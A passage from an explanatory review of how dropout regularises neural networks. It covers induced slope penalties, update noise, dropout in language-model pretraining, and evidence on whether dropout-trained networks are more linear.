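Another variant replaced H with the squared gradient of the loss for the correct word. It reached 84.06 alone, after tuning, and 79.54 with gradient noise. Wei and colleagues justify it as an approximation to H when predictions are confident. Both weightings approach zero as confidence grows, but the squared gradient does so much faster. With two classes and a probability of 0.99 for the correct one, H is 0.0099 and the squared gradient is 0.0001.

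To support the weighting by H, they prove a bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Each of the bound's main terms shrinks when the loss has smaller first or second derivatives at the model's predictions. The bound covers linear models, so the benefit it describes doesn't depend on reducing nonlinearity.

### How much this counts against a curvature penalty

The experiments are good evidence that dropout's benefit to these language models doesn't depend on penalising curvature. An LSTM uses smooth activation functions, so its curvature term is generally nonzero, and leaving it out changes the penalty. The replacement without this term still matched dropout on one data set and beat it on the other.

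The evidence that dropout itself penalises curvature is weaker. Two training methods can reach the same perplexity in different ways, and Wei and colleagues didn't compare the curvature of the resulting networks. They also didn't train with the curvature term added back or used alone, which would have shown whether it helps, harms or has no effect.

The strength of the penalty also complicates the comparison. At q = 0.4 the expansion gives a coefficient of 1/3, but the experiments used 2/3. The closest test of the induced penalty by itself is dropout averaged over 32 masks per step, which had a perplexity of 89.12 on Penn Treebank. The penalty used in the experiments did better on its own, possibly in part because the doubled coefficient made it stronger than the one dropout induces.

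Curvature still affects training after the curvature term is removed from the loss. Gradient descent reduces a slope by using the slope's derivative with respect to the weights, which depends on second derivatives. Dauphin and colleagues showed that the effect can be large. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both had 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. A moderate penalty raised the accuracy of the GELU networks but lowered that of the ReLU networks.

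They then changed only the second derivatives that the software used to compute the penalty's gradient. When they substituted an artificial smooth bump for the ReLU's missing second derivative, the ReLU network nearly matched the GELU network. When they set the GELU's second derivative to zero, the GELU network did as poorly as the unmodified ReLU network. A penalty that contains only slopes can therefore depend on curvature to work.

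### Tests of the curvature term

Dauphin and colleagues also came closer to testing the curvature term directly, though for noise on the weights instead of the hidden units. The expansion has the same two parts, with derivatives taken in the weights. They compared three methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

- adding the noise itself
- adding both second-order terms as a penalty
- adding only the slope term

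The slope term alone consistently gave the largest improvement, which reached 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet. The other two methods helped little. In these networks the curvature term was too large to ignore, and penalising it reduced the benefit.

This supports the decision to leave the curvature term out of a designed penalty. It also shows that noise and a slope penalty aren't interchangeable, so the success of a slope penalty doesn't prove that the noise does the same thing. The result may not apply to dropout, because the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights differs from the curvature of the output with respect to the hidden units.

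In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) try to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as a digit's colour when colour happens to match the label in the training data. They add Gaussian noise to a learned hidden representation of the image, with more noise in the dimensions that correlate most with the label. They also penalise the squared difference between the noisy and noise-free outputs.

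For small noise, the penalty has a slope term and a curvature term, both strongest in the noisiest dimensions. The curvature term vanishes wherever the classifier is locally linear (up to a constant). On coloured digits whose link between colour and label reverses at test time, noise that was stronger in some dimensions than others raised accuracy from about 10% to between 65% and 70%. Noise of equal strength in every dimension didn't help. These comparisons vary the strength and direction of the noise, so they show that direction matters but don't separate the effects of slope and curvature.

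### Gaussian noise in every layer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, study a network with Gaussian noise added to the inputs and to every hidden layer. For the squared loss as defined here, their slope penalty is

Σ_k σ_k² |J_k|²

where σ_k² is the noise variance in layer k, J_k is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to that layer, and |J_k|² is the sum of its squared entries. The noise is equally strong in every unit, so this is a penalty on slope alone. Under dropout, the noise is stronger in units with larger outputs, so each squared slope is multiplied by the squared output of the unit.

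The penalty falls most heavily on the later layers. Take a linear chain with one unit per layer and weights u, v and w, in that order. Its slopes are uvw from the input, vw from the first hidden unit and w from the second. With a noise variance of σ² everywhere, the penalty is

σ²(u²v²w² + v²w² + w²)

The last weight appears in all three terms, while the first appears in only one. In six-layer ReLU networks trained with noise, Camuto and colleagues found that the size of the weights between active units did fall towards the output. Networks trained without noise didn't show this pattern.

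Subtracting the slope penalty from an estimate of the full induced penalty, based on 1,000 noise samples, shows how much the slope penalty leaves out. The experiments used networks with 256 units per layer, noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and two data sets, CIFAR-10 and a set of house prices. The slope penalty was larger than the remainder in all the untrained networks and stayed larger during the first 100 training steps.

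This is a weak test, since a remainder nearly as large as the slope penalty could still pass. It also covers only the start of training, when wide networks behave most like their linear approximations. Camuto and colleagues include the curvature term in the remainder, even though both it and the slope penalty are proportional to the noise variance. Weaker noise therefore doesn't shrink the curvature term relative to the slope penalty.

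Longer training runs provide better evidence. Networks trained with the slope penalty had almost the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise, and both differed clearly from networks trained with neither. In small networks, the average curvature of the loss with respect to the weights was also nearly the same for both methods. As in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the slope penalty reproduces most of the visible effect of the noise.

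Camuto and colleagues also state that, for ReLUs and similar activation functions, the slope penalty is always lower than that of the linear network with the same weights. This isn't always true, because removing the nonlinearity can also lower the penalty. For example, two ReLUs with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1 compute |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1. The linear network with these weights computes x − x = 0, which has a slope of 0.

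### Why a slope penalty favours low frequencies

Camuto and colleagues interpret the slope penalty in terms of frequency. Fourier analysis represents a function as a combination of sine waves, and the high-frequency waves describe its rapid changes.

1. The wave a sin(ωx) has the slope aω cos(ωx), so taking the slope multiplies the size of the wave by its frequency ω.
2. Averaged over whole cycles, the squared slope of this wave is a²ω²/2. Doubling the frequency therefore makes it four times as large.
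3. When we add waves of different frequencies, the products of their slopes average to zero over a common period. The average squared slope of the whole function is then the sum of these values.

Penalizing the squared slope therefore penalizes the size of each wave, and the penalty increases with the square of the frequency. In a real data set the inputs aren't evenly spread, so the waves separate less neatly. Camuto and colleagues' theorem accounts for this by including the density of the data. The penalty also applies only to slopes at the training inputs, so a function could avoid it by oscillating between them.

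In one experiment, researchers trained ReLU networks to reproduce sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Networks trained with noise or with the slope penalty learned functions with less high-frequency content than networks trained with neither. The researchers present this as protection against overfitting. But the target also contained high frequencies, so the noise suppressed part of what the networks were supposed to learn.

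A lower frequency doesn't mean a more linear function. The table compares a penalty on squared slope with a penalty on squared curvature. For the waves, both are averaged over whole cycles.

| Function | Mean squared slope | Mean squared curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| 10x | 100 | 0 |
| sin x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| sin 2x | 2 | 8 |

The slope penalty is 200 times larger for the steep line than for sin x, and it is smallest for a constant function. A penalty on squared curvature would be zero for every straight line and would weight each wave by the fourth power of its frequency.

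Activation noise also penalizes squared curvature, but only at fourth order in the noise. For the squared loss and Gaussian noise of variance s² on one unit with curvature c, the squared gap contributes ¼s⁴c² and the variance contributes another ½s⁴c². For the curve h²/2 at h = 1 with s² = 0.01, these two terms add up to 0.000075, while the slope term is 0.01.

Dropout noise is much larger. On the same curve at q = 1/2, dropout changes h to 0 or 2, so the squared gap is 0.25 and the slope term is 1. Ordinary dropout may therefore penalise squared curvature to some extent. In the LSTM that Wei and colleagues measured, this effect and everything else outside the slope term accounted for about 17% of the average penalty.

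## Noise in the weight updates and the amount of training data

The penalties described so far all come from averaging the loss over the noise, so they leave out the effect of random fluctuations in the gradient steps, called the update-noise effect. Smoothing out these fluctuations does considerable harm in small language models. It should do no harm if dropout worked only through its averaged loss, so no averaged penalty, on nonlinearity or anything else, can fully explain dropout.

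### Averaging over several masks

Wei and colleagues drew k masks for each example, averaged the k losses and followed the gradient of that average. This leaves the penalty that dropout induces unchanged but divides the variance of the mask noise by k. The table lists the best validation perplexity of LSTMs with q = 0.4.

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
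| Dropout, 32 masks per step | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per step | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Ordinary dropout, 1 mask per step | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per step, with added noise | 74.49 | 90.87 |

Averaging over more masks made perplexity worse. With 32 masks, dropout kept about 68% of its improvement on Penn Treebank and 87% on WikiText-2. The induced penalty therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, and the update-noise effect for the rest.

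To check that the missing noise was responsible, Wei and colleagues added it back. They computed the gradients for two extra masks and took the difference, which averages to zero and has twice the variance of the mask noise in a single gradient. Multiplying the difference by the square root of (1 − 1/k)/2 therefore gives it exactly the variance that averaging over k masks removes. With k = 4, adding this noise restored the performance of ordinary dropout. The last row of the table uses their first-order approximation to this noise, which worked about as well.

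Adding the noise back provides stronger evidence than the averaging alone. All the runs used default settings from existing LSTM code, which may have suited one mask per step better than 32, but restoring the noise closed the gap without changing those settings.

It is less clear why the noise helps. In the linear regression that Clara and colleagues analysed, the noise only scatters the weights around the penalised solution. Wei and colleagues mention heuristic arguments that noise drives a network towards weights where the noise is weaker. For dropout, that would favour networks whose loss changes little when the hidden units change, but Wei and colleagues leave a precise explanation to future work.

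### Larger data sets

The effect disappeared on WikiText-103, which has 103 million words, about 50 times as many as WikiText-2. Wei and colleagues used Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information over from earlier passages, and the QRNN, a recurrent network that trains faster than an LSTM. The table lists their best validation perplexities.

| Training method | Transformer-XL, all data | Transformer-XL, a fifth of the data | QRNN, all data |
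|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 29.45 | | |
| Dropout, 1 mask | 23.39 | 46.05 | 34.24 |
| Dropout, 2 masks | 23.13 | 46.07 | 33.35 |
| Dropout, 4 masks | 23.14 | 47.40 | 32.74 |
| Dropout, 8 masks | | | 32.78 |
| Slope penalty alone | 24.12 | | |

On the full data set, averaging over masks did not harm Transformer-XL and improved the QRNN. Dropout still helped a great deal, and the slope penalty alone achieved 88% of its improvement. The penalty's coefficient was again twice the value the expansion gives. With a fifth of the data, averaging over four masks raised perplexity by 1.35, but averaging over two made almost no difference.

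Wei and colleagues suggest that the size of the data set, not the architecture, determines whether the update-noise effect appears. The contrast between Transformer-XL and the LSTMs is weak evidence, because Transformer-XL used a dropout rate of q = 0.1 and the LSTMs used 0.4. The variance of dropout's random multiplier is six times smaller at the lower rate, so there was less noise to remove. The runs on a fifth of the data are a better test because they keep the architecture and dropout rate the same, but they show the effect only at k = 4.

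### The learning-rate term

Zhang and Xu express the effect of gradient descent's finite steps as an extra term in the loss. These steps depart from the smooth path that follows the gradient continuously. For a small learning rate ε, they stay close to the smooth path for a modified loss, which adds ε/4 times the squared length of the gradient to the original loss. For example, if the original loss is w²/2 and ε = 0.1, one step multiplies w by 0.9. Following the smooth path for the same time multiplies w by 0.905 with the original loss and by 0.9003 with the modified loss.

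For dropout on the last hidden layer and the squared loss, this gives

modified loss = test-time loss + induced penalty + (ε/4) × (squared length of the gradient, averaged over masks)

The squared length of the gradient, averaged over masks, equals the squared length of the average gradient plus the variance that the masks cause. Only the variance is part of the update-noise effect, because the first term would remain even if every step averaged over all possible masks.

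In Zhang and Xu's MNIST experiments, the induced penalty accounted for nearly all of dropout's benefit. When they added only the learning-rate term to the ordinary loss, test accuracy was barely higher than without dropout.

This seems to conflict with the Penn Treebank results, where about a third of the improvement came from the update noise. But the learning-rate term is proportional to ε, and Zhang and Xu used small learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05 with a simple network. Their formula also describes only the average path, to first order in ε, so it may miss much of what happens in an LSTM that takes large, noisy steps.

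### Aligned hidden units

Zhang and Xu found that the hidden units of networks trained with dropout tend to align, meaning that their incoming weights (including the bias) point in only a few directions. In one test, a network with ten inputs and 100 hidden units learned a function that a single unit could compute. With dropout, the units' weights ended up pointing in two directions, but without dropout the units didn't align. On CIFAR-10, dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions in a residual network.

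Dropout aligns units mainly through the penalty it induces, not through noise in the weight updates. Zhang and Xu trained a network without dropout until its loss was small, then continued training with either dropout or the penalty formula. The units aligned in both cases. Training without dropout on batches of two examples, which also makes the updates noisy, produced no significant alignment.

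To see why the penalty has this effect, suppose two ReLUs, each with an outgoing weight of 1, must produce a total output of 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, with q = 1/2.

| First unit | Second unit | Outputs at x = 1 | Outputs at x = 2 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, 2 − x) | max(0, 2x − 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 2.5 |
| max(0, x/2) | max(0, x/2) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.25 |

Both networks fit the data, but dropout favours the one whose units contribute equally to the output on every example. Those units are identical, so a single unit could replace them.

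A network with few effective units is simple in one sense, but it can still be nonlinear, and a linear network can need many effective units. A thousand identical ReLUs compute a multiple of one ReLU, which still has a kink, while a linear network that copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs needs hidden units in at least 100 different directions. In another of Zhang and Xu's experiments, a network with 1,000 hidden units had to learn tanh(x − 6) + tanh(x + 6), a curve with two steps. Two units are enough for this function, but no straight line comes close to it. With dropout, the network predicted new points well once it had more than six training examples, which is the number of parameters in a two-unit network, but without dropout it predicted badly.

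Zhang and Xu also study networks that fit the training data exactly and have one input, one hidden layer of ReLUs and an added straight-line term. They prove that if the network's function switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require, a tiny change to the weights can reduce the induced penalty without affecting the fit. The same is true if two units that face the same way have their kinks at different places between the same two neighbouring data points (other than the first two or the last two).

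In this setting, ordinary dropout discourages some kinds of nonlinearity. But the result doesn't imply a general preference for linear functions, because |x| is nonlinear and, like a straight line, never switches the direction of its bend.

### Flatter minima

Zhang and Xu also report that dropout led to flatter minima and higher test accuracy in all four kinds of network they tested. At a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly when the weights change, and many researchers associate this with good performance on new data. Accuracy rose least for a feedforward network on MNIST, from 98.1% to 98.7%, and most for a residual network on CIFAR-100, from 34.1% to 54.7%. Training with the induced penalty gave flatter minima than training with the learning-rate term, so flatness too seems to come mostly from the averaged loss.

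Flatness is a poor measure of linearity because it depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. A network that computes awx, with weights a and w, gives the function x both when a = w = 1 and when a = 10 and w = 0.1. When the loss is zero, Zhang and Xu measure flatness by the average squared slope of the output with respect to the weights, which for this network at x = 1 is a² + w². This is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second, although both networks are linear and have the same penalty under dropout on the hidden unit.

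### A model with noisy labels

The amount of noise in the data also affects how useful dropout is. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) studies this in a teacher–student model, where a fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs and a "student" network learns from the labels. The teacher has M hidden units and the student has K, usually more than it needs. The activation function is S-shaped, all output weights equal 1, and each label includes random noise with standard deviation σ. Training uses each example once. When the number of inputs is very large, a set of differential equations describes training exactly.

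In the main example, two student units learn from one teacher unit, with σ = 0.3 and q = 0.32. Each student unit's weights consist of a part that points in the teacher's direction and an error. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, both units are active on only 46% of the examples, so their errors are less correlated and partly cancel. Each unit also gets fewer updates and matches the teacher less closely, but the student as a whole predicts considerably better.

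Less correlated errors are consistent with the alignment that Zhang and Xu observed. Both student units still learn the teacher's direction, and only their errors become more independent.

Mori and Mignacco derive a formula for the best dropout rate early in training. For one teacher unit and a learning rate of 1, it gives these values of q:

| Label noise σ | 2 student units | 10 student units |
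|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The best dropout rate rises with label noise and with the number of surplus units. The induced penalty can't explain the effect of label noise. With the squared loss and an unlimited supply of new examples, label noise adds σ² to the averaged loss whatever the weights are, so it doesn't change which weights minimise it. Label noise matters only because each weight update is computed from noisy labels. Consistent with this, Mori and Mignacco find that later in training, the effect of label noise on the best dropout rate vanishes as the learning rate approaches zero.

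If each step averaged over many masks, both units would learn from every example again, and their errors would probably become similar. This could be one reason averaging over masks harmed the LSTMs, although those networks saw the same text many times and differ from this model in many other ways.

In this model, when the student and the teacher have the same number of units and the learning rate is small, each student unit normally specialises in one teacher unit. Above a critical dropout rate, the student units never specialise, and they all keep learning the same mixture of teacher units. Having few effective units then means that the student has failed to learn the task.

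### Language models that see each text once

Language models are trained mainly by pretraining, in which they learn to predict words in a large body of general text. If the text is plentiful, the model sees each passage only once, so it has little opportunity to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tests whether dropout is still useful in this case, using BERT, which fills in missing words, and two versions of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next word.

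The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. They were also better at recognising grammatical sentences and answering questions, and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates gave worse results. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended to reduce underfitting, was also worse than using no dropout.

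In the teacher–student model, dropout helps even though training uses each example once, but this benefit depends on the size of the steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, the formula for two student units gives a best dropout rate of zero at all three noise levels in the table.

These results agree with how practice has changed. According to Liu and colleagues, the usual dropout rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and the developers of the open model LLaMA (2023) don't report using dropout. They describe its removal as a recent trend in the pretraining of very large models. Some small research models are also trained without dropout, including those in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026). LLaMA's developers may have used dropout without reporting it, but Liu and colleagues' experiments give developers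 good reason to leave it out.

Dropout remains common when a model sees its data several times. Liu and colleagues turned it on for fine-tuning, the shorter training on a specific task, because fine-tuning took two or three passes over the data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested a similar rule, with no dropout in the first pass and a dropout rate that increases with the number of passes.

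### Repeated data

The supply of text is growing more slowly than computing power, so developers increasingly train on the same text more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly text loses value when repeated. A second pass was worth nearly as much as new text. Repeated text fell to half the value of new text after four or five passes in shorter training runs, and after about ten in the longest ones.

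With many more passes over the same data, models overfit and dropout becomes useful again. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Without dropout, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about 28 passes. The table lists the average accuracy on six benchmarks. The diffusion model in the second row learns to restore randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

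| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 46.83% |
| Diffusion model | 48.08% |
| Next-word prediction, weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Next-word prediction, dropout in the feed-forward layers (q = 0.1) | 51.30% |

A dropout rate of 0.3 in the feed-forward layers also worked well, but 0.5 was too high. In the attention layers, a rate of 0.1 stopped the held-out loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark results. Gao and colleagues didn't compare different numbers of masks per step, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the induced penalty and how much from the update noise.

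Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also found that dropout helped an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, but the diffusion model stayed ahead at every dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Which type does better may depend on how well each is regularised. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong weight decay substantially improved diffusion models too, and that the two types then reached similar losses.

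Adding noise to the input text, rather than to the hidden units as dropout does, can also reduce overfitting on repeated text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered a small model's best held-out loss from 4.015 to 3.841, and the model reached its best loss after 28 passes instead of 16.

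Weight decay may also be more competitive with dropout than the comparison by Gao and colleagues suggests. Their results kept improving as they raised weight decay to 0.5, the largest value they tried. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that the best weight decay for a fixed amount of data is 30 times the usual value. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best value rose with the number of passes over the data and reached 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. A fairer comparison would tune weight decay as carefully as the dropout rate.

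## Whether networks trained with dropout are measurably more linear

If dropout favours linearity, networks trained with it should be more linear than similar networks trained without it. Few studies have made this comparison. Most of them count the linear pieces that make up a network's function, and the count is more often higher with dropout than lower.

### Measures of nonlinearity

A ReLU network divides its input space into *linear regions*. All the inputs in a region activate the same units, so the network computes a single linear function (plus a constant) throughout it. Researchers count these regions, measure their size, or count the *stable* units, which are either active on every permitted input or inactive on every one.

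The number of regions doesn't depend on how much the slope changes from one to the next. If we multiply ten ReLUs with different kinks by 0.001 and add them to the function x, the result has 11 regions, but its slope only rises from 1 to 1.01. The function |x| has only two regions, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1.

Neighbouring regions can even have the same slope. A network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has two regions, because a different unit is active on each side of zero, yet its output is always x. Removing the ReLUs and keeping the same weights gives x − (−x) = 2x, so the original network has an identity gap of |x| even though it is exactly linear. Counting stable units is an equally poor way to estimate the identity gap, because a unit that is always inactive counts as stable however negative its pre-activation is.

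Another approach is to fit a linear map from one layer's outputs to the next layer's and see how much of the variance it predicts. In residual networks and transformers, the fit can be good just because each block changes its input only slightly. Suppose h is a standard normal variable and a block outputs h + 0.1|h|. A straight line predicts 99.6% of the output's variance but none of the variance in 0.1|h|, the part the block added.

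One can also replace activation functions with the identity, continue training, and count how many can be replaced before accuracy falls. This comes closest to measuring the identity gap of individual units. But the weights adapt during the extra training, so the result shows how much nonlinearity the task needs, not how much the original network used.

### Counts of linear regions

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks trained on MNIST with dropout, with batch normalisation and with neither. They plotted the linear regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space for networks with three hidden layers of 20 units. The network trained with dropout at q = 0.2 had many more regions than the one trained with neither, and its regions were concentrated around the decision boundaries, where the predicted class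 changes. Networks with ten units per layer, trained to separate two spirals, showed the same pattern.

These small networks were for illustration. The main experiment used networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Zhang and Wu moved a short distance in 100 random directions from each of 1,000 test images and counted the regions they entered. Batch normalisation and a smaller learning rate usually led to more regions, but Zhang and Wu don't report an increase for dropout.

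*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest increase. Plate and colleagues wanted to find the inputs that minimise a trained network's output, which takes longer if the network has many regions and few stable units. They trained dropout networks on a function of two inputs with several hills and valleys. The networks had 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 units, small enough to count every region. The table compares 240 dropout networks with matching networks trained without dropout. It also includes ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Plate and colleagues tested ℓ1 regularisation on two further functions.

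| Training method | Number of regions, relative to training without it | Change in share of stable units |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, q = 0.1 | 4.1 times | −20 percentage points |
| Dropout, q = 0.2 | 3.5 times | −21 percentage points |
| ℓ1 regularisation, strength 0.00001 | 0.82 times | +12 percentage points |
| ℓ1 regularisation, strength 0.001 | 0.28 times | +38 percentage points |

Dropout and strong ℓ1 regularisation thus had opposite effects on the number of regions, though both are used to reduce overfitting. The fall in stable units is less certain. Plate and colleagues identify stable units from calculated bounds on each pre-activation, which are wider than its true range. In the dropout networks the bounds were 13 to 15 times further apart, so some units counted as unstable may actually be stable, though this doesn't affect the region counts.

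Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam (2019), in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, found no consistent effect. They trained very small networks on MNIST, with dropout at q = 0.3 on the last layer only. A plus sign marks a count they stopped early.

| Units in each hidden layer | Regions, no dropout | Regions, dropout | Accuracy, no dropout | Accuracy, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
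| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2,050 | 3,548 | 84.0% | 79.5% |
| 5, 5, 10, 10 | 18,350 | 37,000+ | 82.9% | 85.6% |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 108,000+ | 113,000+ | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10,548 | 7,909 | 85.4% | 63.0% |
| 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 36,912 | 47,256 | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 211,000 | 700,000+ | 93.9% | 91.7% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 21,700 | 6,274 | 89.0% | 74.2% |
| 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10 | 12,676 | 232,479 | 89.6% | 82.4% |
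| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 261,000 | 223,000 | 92.6% | 90.5% |

With dropout, the number of regions rose in five of the nine networks, fell in three and was unclear in one. The changes range from an 18-fold increase to a decrease of more than two thirds, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the pattern. Dropout also lowered accuracy in eight of the nine networks, which were probably too small to benefit from it.

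These counts are evidence against the idea that dropout leaves a network with fewer linear pieces. They don't show that dropout makes the function more nonlinear, because the extra pieces might have almost the same slope as their neighbours. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports that the density of regions grows with model size and so is a poor guide to how complex a trained network is.

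### Regions around the data

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that dropout should encourage large linear regions around the training inputs. Zhang and Wu's measurements allow a rough check, although they used test images. For each class, they found the point in an image's linear region where the network gives that class its highest probability. They used the distance from the image to the farthest of these points as an informal measure of the region's size. They also counted how many classes the network predicts within the region.

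| Network | Size, no dropout | Size, dropout | Classes, no dropout | Classes, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, learning rate 0.001 | 26.4 | 25.3 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| MNIST, learning rate 0.0001 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 8.77 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 27.1 | 25.3 | 7.81 | 2.90 |

Dropout hardly changed the size of the regions, which became slightly smaller in two of the three cases. It reduced the number of classes per region, so decision boundaries were less likely to run through the regions that contain data. The regions at the decision boundaries became narrower. Dropout therefore seems to have moved the boundaries and the small regions without making the function linear over a wider area around the data.

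Zhang and Wu also measured a closer proxy for how much the function bends. In each region, they computed the direction of input change that shifts the balance between the two most likely classes fastest. This direction was very similar in neighbouring regions, so crossing from one region to the next often changed the function little. In the fully connected networks, they report that batch normalisation slightly reduced this similarity and dropout had no effect. In the convolutional networks, dropout reduced the similarity too. If dropout were straightening the function, the similarity should have increased.

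The test is limited because dropout made little difference to accuracy in these networks. It changed accuracy from 97.8% to 97.5% and from 98.0% to 98.2% in the two MNIST comparisons, and from 68.2% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10. A network that overfits badly without dropout might show a different pattern. Dropout did have one consistent effect on the units, which was to make the boundaries where they kink more nearly parallel. This fits with the aligned hidden units that Zhang and Xu found.

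### Removing activation functions

Another question is whether greater linearity would help a network if dropout did produce it. Two studies pushed trained networks towards linearity with an explicit penalty. Both replace an activation function f with a mixture of f and the identity:

f_α(z) = αz + (1 − α) f(z)

At α = 0 the mixture is the original function, and at α = 1 it is the identity. For a ReLU, the mixture is a leaky ReLU with slope α, so Drop-Activation's test-time network uses the same function with α = q. Here, however, α is trainable, and the penalty pushes it towards 1.

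Ben Dror, Raviv and colleagues (2021) wanted to make networks shallower and therefore faster. In *Layer Folding*, they gave each layer its own α and added a multiple of Σ(1 − α²) to the loss. After training, they replaced every activation function whose α had passed 0.9 with the identity, so that the layers on either side could merge into one.

On MNIST, fully connected networks with up to ten layers kept their accuracy until only two nonlinear layers remained. Residual networks with 20 to 56 layers lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to about eight nonlinear layers, and on CIFAR-100 down to about ten. With fewer nonlinear layers, accuracy dropped sharply. VGG networks, which have no shortcuts between layers, reached similar limits. The amount of nonlinearity needed therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the original depth.

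Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, gave each channel its own α instead of each layer, which let them remove more of the nonlinearity. A channel is a group of units in a convolutional layer that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. They also trained a new network from scratch with each resulting pattern of linear and nonlinear channels. The table gives test accuracy.

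| Network and data | Original | Linearised after training | Same pattern, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| ResNet56 without shortcuts, CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| PyramidNet110, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| ResNet56 without shortcuts, CIFAR-100 | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

Linearising the networks lowered test accuracy in all five cases, by between 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points. That is a modest loss for removing so much nonlinearity, but one would expect accuracy to rise if linearity were useful in itself. In another run, a ResNet56 reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 with an average of only 2.7 nonlinear units along a path from input to output.

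Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff linearised about 80% of the channels at different points in training, and the networks they linearised later did better. The timing made the most difference within the first 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and on the harder data sets. Nonlinearity appears to help most early in training, even if the finished network can do without much of it. Activation noise normally acts from the first step, when a strong push towards linearity would do the most harm.

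These experiments were designed to remove as much nonlinearity as possible, so they don't rule out a benefit from a weaker push towards linearity. Drop-Activation at q = 0.05 applies such a push, and it slightly improved accuracy on the same kinds of data, though perhaps partly because of its leaky ReLU.

In transformers, by contrast, *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear* (2024) reports that a regulariser designed to reduce linearity between layers improved results. However, the paper's measure of linearity depends heavily on how little each block changes its input.

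Neither of the two linearisation studies compares networks trained with and without dropout, and none of the region studies measures the identity gap. A fairly simple experiment would be to train matching networks with and without dropout, run them on new inputs, and compute the distance between each network's output and that of the linear network with the same weights. Dividing this distance by the size of the output would keep smaller outputs from being mistaken for greater linearity. Repeating the experiment with Drop-Activation would test the claim where it has the most theoretical support.

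### Estimating the penalty from trained networks

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient matching to estimate the penalty dropout applied to a trained network, instead of measuring the network's linearity. If training has settled at a minimum of the ordinary loss plus some penalty, the gradients of the two must cancel there. The unknown penalty's gradient at that point is therefore the negative of the ordinary loss's gradient, which is easy to compute.

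The method has three steps.

1. Train a network with dropout, then switch the dropout off and compute the gradient g of the loss over the whole training set.
2. Choose a candidate penalty with an unknown strength λ, such as λ times the sum of squared weights, and compute its gradient.
3. Find the λ for which the two gradients come closest to cancelling, and calculate what share of the squared length of g the penalty accounts for.

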